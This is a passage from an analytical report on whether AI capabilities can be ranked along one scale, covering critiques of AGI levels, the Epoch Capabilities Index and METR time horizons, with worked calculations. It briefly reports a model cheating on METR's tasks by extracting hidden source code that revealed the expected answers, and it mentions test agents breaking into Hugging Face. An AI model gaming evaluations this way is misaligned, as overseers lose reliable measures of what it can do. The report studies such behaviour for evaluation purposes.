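No single order of stages fits both people and language models. A ten-year-old can retell yesterday's story but cannot do calculus, while GPT-5 scores full marks on calculus and zero on recalling stories from earlier sessions. Whichever ability is placed first, either the child or GPT-5 has the later one without the earlier one. So even if language models acquire abilities in a regular order, that order differs from the human one, and human intuitions about what is easy are a poor guide to what a model can already do.

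### Kelly's objection that intelligence has no single dimension

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence is not one quantity. People and animals have many kinds of thinking in different proportions. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also argued that designing a mind involves trade-offs, so no system could be best at everything.

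The first part of his argument is right about most comparisons. GPT-5 can recall more facts than almost any adult but retains less from last week, and the scores don't show which matters more. But his conclusion does not follow, because a system could exceed people on every dimension. It would then clearly be smarter than they are, even if nobody could agree on how to rank earlier systems. On a smaller scale, GPT-5 compares to GPT-4 in this way, matching it in some domains and exceeding it in the rest.

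The claim about trade-offs is a real obstacle to such a system, but it is an empirical claim, and evidence from recent general models has weakened it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models improved in seven of the ten domains without getting worse in the other three. Trade-offs may still appear near the limits of what is possible, or between accuracy and cost, but they have not forced developers to give up one broad ability to gain another.

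Kelly's point about rankings matters more for a gate than the possibility of a system that beats everyone at everything. A model could help someone build a weapon while it was still worse than most people at many other things. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise list an AI able to create pandemic pathogens, and another able to attack critical infrastructure, as systems that could arrive before or after AGI.

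### Uneven abilities

Researchers call a model's abilities "jagged" when it is very strong in some areas and weak in others. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) compared two abilities that one might expect to rise together. They asked 30 versions of 19 models to produce as many distinct, coherent ideas as they could for 155 scientific questions, then compared the results with those from a similar test of general creativity. The correlation was 0.76, so scores on one test account for about 58% of the variation in scores on the other. However, the models ranked differently on the two tests. Anthropic's models did relatively better on the scientific questions, while OpenAI's improved on the general ones but levelled off on the scientific ones.

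In these results, general and scientific creativity are related but don't fall on a single scale. A model's general creativity roughly predicts its scientific creativity, but ranking two models by the first can put them in the wrong order for the second. The scores also depend on an OpenAI model's judgments of whether each idea was coherent and new, and those judgments could have favoured some styles of answer.

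In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) explain the unevenness by arguing that AI improves fastest where training data are plentiful and success is easy to measure, as in programming and mathematics. They argue that it improves slowly at things people do without leaving much of a record, such as noticing that their own approach is failing. They asked three leading models to build an app for practising chess endgames in which one move wins. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often filled the app with impossible positions, which a novice programmer would probably have checked for. The researchers accept that later models may get this right.

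The order in which abilities arrive may depend on what data developers collect and what they measure. If so, two companies with different data could see abilities arrive in different orders, and one company could change the order by buying new data. That would be a serious problem for any scheme that treats one ability as an early warning of another.

The gaps may still fill in as models improve. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains and GPT-5 in only one, so weaknesses that looked fundamental in 2023 had partly gone two years later. But the scores also became less even. The difference between the best and worst domains grew from 8 points to 10, and the standard deviation from 2.7 to 3.1, because GPT-5 reached full marks in two domains while its memory storage stayed at zero. The scale will make later models look more even than they are, because it caps each domain at 10 even when a model far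 exceeds an educated adult.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

The AI researcher François Chollet made a different objection in 2019. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), he argued that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. By this measure, two systems with identical scores could differ greatly in intelligence if one had practised on millions of similar problems and the other on ten.

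A level reached through practice predicts little about how a system will perform on an unfamiliar task, which is a problem for stage models. *Levels of AGI* partly accounts for this by including the ability to learn new skills among the tasks a general system must perform, but it doesn't specify how much weight that ability should have.

Chollet helped create a series of tests for this purpose. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Leading models scored below 1% when it came out in March 2026. In September, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

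Those scores weaken the claim that language models can only repeat what they have practised, but having a skill is still different from being able to learn one. The gap between the two figures raises a further difficulty because, as Burnell and colleagues point out, a model's measured intelligence depends on the software around it, much as a person seems cleverer with a calculator. They would therefore test the model and its software together. A developer deciding whether to release the model alone would need to know what other people's software could add to its abilities.

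### AGI as a milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no capability threshold will bring sudden economic change. Companies have to redesign their work around a new technology, and customers and regulators have to accept it, which can take decades. Businesses and governments would therefore learn little about what to do from an announcement that a laboratory had built AGI.

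This contradicts *Levels of AGI*, which suggests that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid social change once achieved". Morris and colleagues left adoption out of their definitions because they did not want legal or social obstacles to determine whether a system counts as AGI. That makes a level easier to measure but weakens its connection to effects on society. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that to transform an economy, a technology must be general, keep improving, spread widely and lead to further inventions.

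Disagreement over the definition of AGI adds to the problem. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that range from matching human flexibility and reliability to beating the smartest people at every cognitive skill. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The forecasts are 69 years apart, although the two achievements might seem to be the same. If a law took effect "when AGI arrives", people would disagree about its starting date.

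Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for economic effects and weaker for accidents and attacks, which can happen without wide adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, and no customer had used them. The incident shows that a particular capability, in this case hacking, can matter as soon as it exists, which is the assumption behind capability thresholds. It does not make AGI a useful milestone, because the agents' ability to hack was what mattered.

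### Whether language models are the right route

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that they lack a model of the physical world, lasting memory and a real ability to plan, and he favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. If he is right, a developer that follows OpenAI's levels using language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and another developer could get ahead by a route that the levels do not describe.

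One of his arguments is that errors accumulate. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Later evidence counts against this argument. Mineault and colleagues compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time with the length they complete half of the time. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 80% length would be about 0.3 times the 50% length, as it was for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the ratio has been about 0.2, which means that the risk falls as a task goes on. Over the same period, the length of task that models complete half of the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours.

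Errors still accumulate, but more slowly than LeCun's calculation implies, and developers have made each error much rarer. People remain far better at recovering from errors, with a ratio of 0.04. LeCun's point about memory has held up better, at least up to GPT-5, which scored zero for storing new information. These results don't show whether his own approach would do better, because other approaches could succeed even if language models do.

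Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, explained in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can dominate without being the best, often because it suits the computers of its time. Researchers had the main ingredients of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but the approach took off only in the 2010s, after they began to use graphics chips built for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did similar work with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

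Leading developers all build similar models, but on Hooker's account this is poor evidence that intelligence requires such models. The companies buy similar chips, which make some designs practical and others impractical. Recent progress has not weakened the argument, because Hooker would expect heavy investment in the winning design. The argument is also difficult to test, since nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done with the same funding. *Levels of AGI* would still apply if AI developed along a different path, because it rates what a system can do and ignores how it works. A level based on the usual sequence of abilities in language models might not, since a system with a different design could acquire them in another order.

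## The Epoch Capabilities Index: whether one number can rank models

Ranking models by a profile of ten abilities requires deciding how much each ability counts. The research institute Epoch AI avoids setting those weights by hand. Its Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical procedure to infer one number for each AI model from the model's results on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of the five researchers work there.

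The index depends on only one of the three claims in the single-path assumption, that capability has one dimension. Its calculation uses no information about how developers built a model, when they released it or which abilities came first.

### How the formula works

Developers rarely test all their models on the same benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being useful once every good model scores close to 100%. Suppose an old model has taken only an easy test and a new model only a hard one. Their scores aren't directly comparable, but a third model's scores on both tests show how much harder the hard one is. With enough of these overlaps, researchers can place every model and benchmark on one scale. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

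The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark, between 0 and 1, as follows:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- **C** is the model's capability. This is the number that the index reports.
- **D** is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
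- **α** is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- **e** is the mathematical constant 2.718.

On a graph the formula gives an S-shaped curve, nearly flat for models that find the benchmark much too hard or much too easy, and steepest in the middle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, the prediction for ARC-AGI takes three steps:

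- The model's capability exceeds the difficulty by 150 − 145.4 = 4.6.
- Multiplying by the slope gives 4.6 × 0.21 = 0.966.
- The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^−0.966) = 1 / 1.381, or 72%.

| Capability | Predicted score on ARC-AGI | Predicted score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 145 | 48% | 49% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 165 | 98% | 83% |
| 167 | 99% | 85% |

ARC-AGI separates models well between 140 and 150 but hardly at all above 165, where WeirdML is still slightly informative.

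The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown at first, so a computer starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Epoch AI's current version of the index also gives each model a 90% interval, the range that probably contains its capability. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, uses each model's best score across its settings, and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores.

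The units are arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would give the same predictions. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI writes that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each interval comes from the modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ, where moving from 85 to 100 is not the same gain as moving from 115 to 130. This is a good reason to distrust distances on the index, but it is less of a problem for rankings, because stretching part of the scale and redrawing the curves to match would leave the models in the same order.

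### How much one number captures

Every benchmark has a positive slope, so the formula predicts that a model with higher capability will do better on every benchmark. It cannot represent two models that each beat the other on some benchmarks, so the procedure treats that pattern as error.

Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would give informative results, and they suggest that later versions use several dimensions.

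The simple version fits the data fairly well. Its predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The remaining errors differ between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and better on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were optimising for different things.

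A better check is to compare the index with data that wasn't used to build it. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while a single benchmark typically accounted for 62%. Epoch AI has since added the time horizons to the benchmarks behind the index, so the same comparison would no longer be independent.

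Epoch AI also influences the ranking through its choice of benchmarks, even though it never assigns a weight to an ability. If it split one benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, that benchmark would count about twice as much, although no model had answered any new questions. Ho and colleagues think their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### The search for a second dimension

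Researchers can use principal component analysis to check how many dimensions a set of scores has. The first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The second is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. If the first component has positive weights on every benchmark and accounts for a large share of the variation, statisticians call it a general factor. In tests of human intelligence, the general factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

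In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied this method to the index's data. He used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variation and weighted a wide range of benchmarks fairly evenly. Estimating missing scores this way tends to make the data look more orderly than they are, so the true share of variation may be lower.

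The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce, but it was easy to interpret. It gave positive weights to benchmarks in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weights to video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all from Anthropic and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues describe the same profile as strong coding with poor vision and mathematics.

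Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used more recent models and wrote down the hypotheses before seeing the data. The scores came from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Zhu analysed the 96 configurations (each one model at one reasoning setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

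Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional documents or customer service. Zhu had predicted that these four would form a separate factor once the analysis accounted for release dates, but they did not. A second dimension may still exist, because with only 96 configurations, a second component has to be quite large to be distinguishable from chance.

Zhu then tried to predict each of these four benchmarks from the other eleven. A single average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors together accounted for 81%. The three factors did better than the average with linear methods, which predicted best overall, but worse with methods that use decision trees. For a rough forecast of an untested score, one number is therefore nearly as useful as three. About a fifth of the variation remains unexplained, so a model can still be unexpectedly good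 or bad at something.

### Why scores rise together

A general factor describes a pattern of correlations but doesn't show what causes them. Psychologists have argued about the cause since 1904, when Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He thought a single mental power was responsible. Godfrey Thomson replied that a general factor would also appear if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them.

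Time is another reason that language models' scores on different tests correlate. Taller children know more words because they are usually older, and the correlation mostly disappears among children of the same age. Similarly, if separate teams at every company improve coding and translation each year, scores on the two will correlate across several years of models even if the skills have nothing in common.

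Both Zhu and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tested this by removing the part of each score that release date predicts. In that paper, which David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute wrote in 2026, the first component's share across 19 models fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu used a related measure, which fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This was a tenth of a point short of the fall of at least 15 points that Zhu had predicted, so Zhu reported the test as failed. The near miss means little, because the uncertainty ranged from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. In both studies, time seems to explain part of the general factor, but a substantial general factor remains after the adjustment.

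Similar training could explain much of the rest. Developers train on overlapping collections of web text, use similar designs and copy each other's successful methods. A company with more computing power and better data can improve its models at everything. Scores would then correlate because companies differ in resources, even if the models have no single underlying ability.

The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are widely used and economically valuable, and developers work hardest on the same kind of task. Developers may also train for particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI thinks is more common among models with downloadable weights. A skill that no customer wants and no company advertises is unlikely to be in the data, so the index probably wouldn't show it if that skill failed to improve with the others.

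Burnham describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, abilities are independent, but customers want all of them, so developers invest in each separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Burnham regards Anthropic's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because the company's heavy investment in coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. He suggests testing models on an unusual task they have not been trained on and checking whether the scores follow general capability. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what the models have been trained on.

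A developer with capability thresholds would need different precautions in the two worlds. In a deep world, a jump in general capability would be a warning sign of new dangerous abilities, including ones nobody had thought to test for. In a contingent world, a company could create such an ability by buying the right training data, with little change in the general score.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

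*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* claims that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has since declined. Krakauer compared seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 with seven released between April and September 2024. His five benchmarks covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

| | March 2023 – March 2024 | April – September 2024 |
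|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 | 7 |
| Average score | 59% | 80% |
| Share of the first component | 92% | 77% |
| Effective dimensionality | 1.19 | 1.62 |

Effective dimensionality measures how evenly the variation is spread across components. It equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ is the amount of variation each component captures. With five benchmarks, it ranges from 1, when one component captures all the variation, to 5, when all five capture the same amount.

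Krakauer attributes the change to developers specialising, for example in models that reason at length before answering. Developers did specialise, but the figures could have changed even if they hadn't. The earlier group covers 13 months and includes GPT-4 and the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat, while the later group covers six months. When models are closer in general ability, their individual strengths and weaknesses account for more of the difference between them, even if those strengths and weaknesses have not grown.

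To see how large this effect can be, suppose a model's score on each of five tests is the sum of its general ability and an unrelated ability specific to that test.

| | Wide range of models | Narrow range of models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of general ability | 3 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of each specific ability | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between any two tests | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Share of the first component | 92% | 75% |
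| Effective dimensionality | 1.18 | 1.71 |

Halving the spread in general ability, with no increase in specialisation, produces almost exactly the change that Krakauer reports. The correlation between two tests is the general variance divided by the total variance, which is 9/10 for the wide range and 2.25/3.25 for the narrow one. For five equally correlated tests, the first component's share is (1 + 4 × the correlation) / 5.

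Saturated tests would similarly lower the first component's share. The average score was 80%, and some models were near the maximum on the easier benchmarks, where the formula behind the Epoch index also predicts almost no difference between them. Small flaws, such as a faulty question or a badly worded prompt, then affect the models' order more, so a saturated test correlates less with the others.

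Krakauer also reports a share of 64% on four benchmarks for models released since September 2024, but only four models had the necessary scores. He calls his results provisional, and a second component did not pass his test for standing out from chance in either group of seven. A convincing study would need many models released within a few months of each other and tested on benchmarks that none of them had nearly mastered.

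Krakauer's evidence for a trade-off, in which a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another, is also weaker than it seems, because his method produces negative correlations even without one. He removed the first component and found that seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative, averaging −0.24. But the first component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average. Each model's remainders then add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on others. For five tests with equal spread, this alone gives an average correlation of −0.25.

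In the remainders, competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming. This could reflect two real groups of abilities beneath the general factor.

### Reversals among the leading models

In September 2026 Epoch AI's index put GPT-6 Astra at 167 and Anthropic's best model at 165. If the index's formula held exactly, Astra would have done better on every benchmark. On a benchmark with a difficulty of about 166, it would have led by 10 percentage points if the slope were like ARC-AGI's, or by 4 if it were like WeirdML's. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* collected results that it treats as comparable, and Astra did not do better in all of them.

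| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Scientific work on a computer | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming as an agent | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| OSWorld 2 | Operating a computer | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |

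The differences on OSWorld 2 and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are too small to mean much. According to Anthropic's figures, its Opus 5.5 also beats Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Fable 5.1 trails. The reversal is clearer on AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra is 10 points ahead on one and almost 8 behind on the other.

Each model is better at some tasks, so the choice of benchmarks can decide which comes out ahead overall. In September, Artificial Analysis erased one model's lead over another by revising the benchmarks in its competing index. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 to 61 when Astra came out. Four days later the company dropped a saturated science test and added new tests, and the lead shrank to 57–55. Three days after that, it added Terminal-Bench and a version of AutomationBench, and the models tied at 53. The models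 did not change during that week. The company had good reasons for each revision, but the revisions moved the two models' scores by more than the gap between them on the Epoch index.

The ranking of newer models also depends on the benchmark. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that the model, which came out in November, scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 69.9% to 61.2% on FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark, but that Gemini led by 53.9% to 51.4% on AutomationBench.

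OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* compares it with Fable 5.2 on six benchmarks. Astra scored higher on four, including legal work, where it got 15% and Fable got 7.2%. Fable led by about a point on each of the other two, modifying code and designing three-dimensional parts.

Some of these comparisons are uneven. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.3% and Fable 72.8%. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard had excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable.

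The scoring method can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, when graders use a checklist. Opus leads by 1,800 to 1,785 on the same benchmark's Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess.

### What the index can and cannot tell a gatekeeper

The index ranks models reliably when their scores are far apart. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 140.9 to 143.7 for OpenAI's o1 and 145.3 to 148.5 for its successor, o3, so their order is fairly secure. The interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released between the two, is 142.6 to 147.3, which overlaps both. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the two-point gap between Astra and its rival equals about seven weeks of progress. That gap is too small to establish which model is more capable in general, let alone at any particular task.

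A developer could reasonably use the index to choose models for further tests, because a high score suggests that many abilities have improved. But a low score is not a good reason to skip a test. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. A model that designs proteins might have no score, since it could not take even four of the benchmarks.

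The index includes few tests of dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The first two use subsets of the general index's benchmarks, but those include almost none for cybersecurity, so Epoch AI added 34 to build the third. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos, the model the company withheld partly because of its hacking ability, has a cybersecurity score but no general score.

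Suppose a developer tests for hacking only when a model's general index reaches 150. A new model has a general index of 145, but intensive training has brought its cybersecurity index to 165. On a hacking benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.21, the general index predicts a score of 4%, and the cybersecurity index predicts 74%. The developer would release the model without testing it for hacking. Adding that benchmark to the other 59 used to estimate the general index would help little, because the estimate also has to fit the other scores, and one surprising score would change it only slightly.

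A single release sometimes improves some abilities much more than others. Anthropic reports that the score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools rose from 65.6% for Fable 5.1 to 74.2% for Fable 5.2. On RoboDojo, in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, the score rose from 27.6% to 64.9%. No company lists robot control as a dangerous capability, but a capability that is listed could improve just as suddenly.

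Testing conditions are another obstacle. Anthropic measured its published scores mostly with the models' safeguards on. That is appropriate for customers, who will use the models that way, but the scores can understate what a model would do for someone who got past the safeguards.

Even a cybersecurity index based on tests of models without safeguards would only rank the models. All of them might meet OpenAI's definition of Critical, or none might, and only direct tests like those OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra could determine which.

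## METR's time horizons: how surely neighbouring models can be ranked

The Epoch index has arbitrary units, so one can't infer what a model can do from a score of 150 alone. METR uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

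A developer or regulator could set a limit in this unit, such as ten hours. Like the Epoch index, such a limit treats capability as one dimension, though only for the kinds of work METR tests. It also requires measurements precise enough to distinguish a model just below ten hours from one just above.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's current set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1, consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

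- METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. For each task it uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
- The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
- METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The 50% horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

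The horizon does not measure how long a model can work. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people.

METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve, which one can write as:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and β is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 1/2. For a success rate of 80%, (t / h)^β must equal 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1, and about a tenth if the slope is 0.6.

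Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of almost 12 hours in March 2026, and METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That corresponds to a slope of about 0.6, which gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The curve is shallow partly because how long a task takes people only loosely predicts how difficult it is for a model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

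Two models can also rank differently on their 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6, and model B has a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 1.2. A's 80% horizon is then 24 minutes and B's is 57 minutes. Someone who needs dependable work would prefer B, while an attacker who can try many times and check the results might prefer A. These reversals may often be noise, because METR found that one slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each.

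### The probability that one model is ahead

METR (2026) published an interval with each horizon when it introduced the current tasks in January. It calculates each interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample of task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve to each sample.

| Model | 50% horizon, minutes | Interval, minutes | Standard error of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 | 0.371 |
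| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 | 0.360 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 | 0.255 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 58–170 | 0.274 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 | 0.306 |

The last column is calculated from METR's intervals, taken as 95% intervals. They are lopsided in minutes but more symmetrical as ratios, so the calculation uses natural logarithms, with errors assumed to be roughly normal on that scale. A 95% interval then spans 3.92 standard errors.

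If the errors in the two horizons are also independent, the probability that Opus 4.5 is ahead of GPT-5 takes four steps:

- The standard error for Opus 4.5 is ln(729/170) / 3.92 = 0.371. The same calculation gives 0.360 for GPT-5.
- The gap between the models is ln(320/214) = 0.402.
- The standard error of the gap is √(0.371² + 0.360²) = 0.517.
- The gap is therefore 0.402 / 0.517 = 0.78 standard errors. In a normal distribution, the probability of a value below 0.78 standard errors happens to be 0.78 as well.

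| Comparison | Ratio of horizons | Gap in standard errors | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 ahead of Opus 4 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Opus 4.5 ahead of GPT-5 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 ahead of o3 | 1.8 | 1.29 | 0.90 |
| Opus 4.5 ahead of o3 | 2.6 | 2.16 | 0.98 |
| Opus 4.5 ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.3 | 3.48 | Over 0.99 |

A 0.69 probability of picking the better model is only modestly better than a coin toss. For two models with errors as large as Opus 4.5's, one measured horizon must be about 2.4 times the other to give 95% confidence about which model's horizon is longer. If horizons double every four months, a gap of that size represents about five months of progress.

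These probabilities are only illustrations, because they assume the models' errors are independent, and the models took the same tasks. If the long tasks in the sample are unusually easy, both horizons will be too high, and the gap between them will be more reliable than either number. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the probability that Opus 4.5 is ahead of GPT-5 would rise from 0.78 to 0.86. METR could estimate this probability by repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks, using the same sample for both models, and counting how often each came out ahead, but it calculates each model's interval separately.

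METR changed its set of tasks in January, which gives a rough check on how reliably its horizons rank models. Seven models in its comparison had horizons on both the old and new sets, and their order was the same on both, although one horizon fell by 57% and another rose by 55%. The check is weaker than it looks, because METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks. The gaps between models were less stable than their order. For example, Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones.

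In March, METR revised the January values after finding that its procedure had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In the extreme case where Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and GPT-5 lost nothing, the probability that Opus 4.5 is ahead would drop to 0.64.

### Errors that the intervals leave out

The intervals don't account for error in the human times, which is large. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

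ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by only 14%, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The direction of the error is unclear, because taking account of people who failed a task raises the horizons by 28–47%, while METR thought that correcting for noisy times might lower Opus 4.6's by 25–40%.

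An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the ranking and the ratios between horizons unchanged. It can still change which models exceed a ten-hour limit, because the limit is a fixed number of hours.

The shape of the fitted curve also means that a model's 50% horizon can get shorter when the model succeeds at more tasks. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The 50% horizon fell because failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

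Equal ratios may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how task difficulty for AI models varies with task length, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Two models of similar ability could have quite different horizons within that 2-to-30-minute range.

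Cheating can change the result even more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
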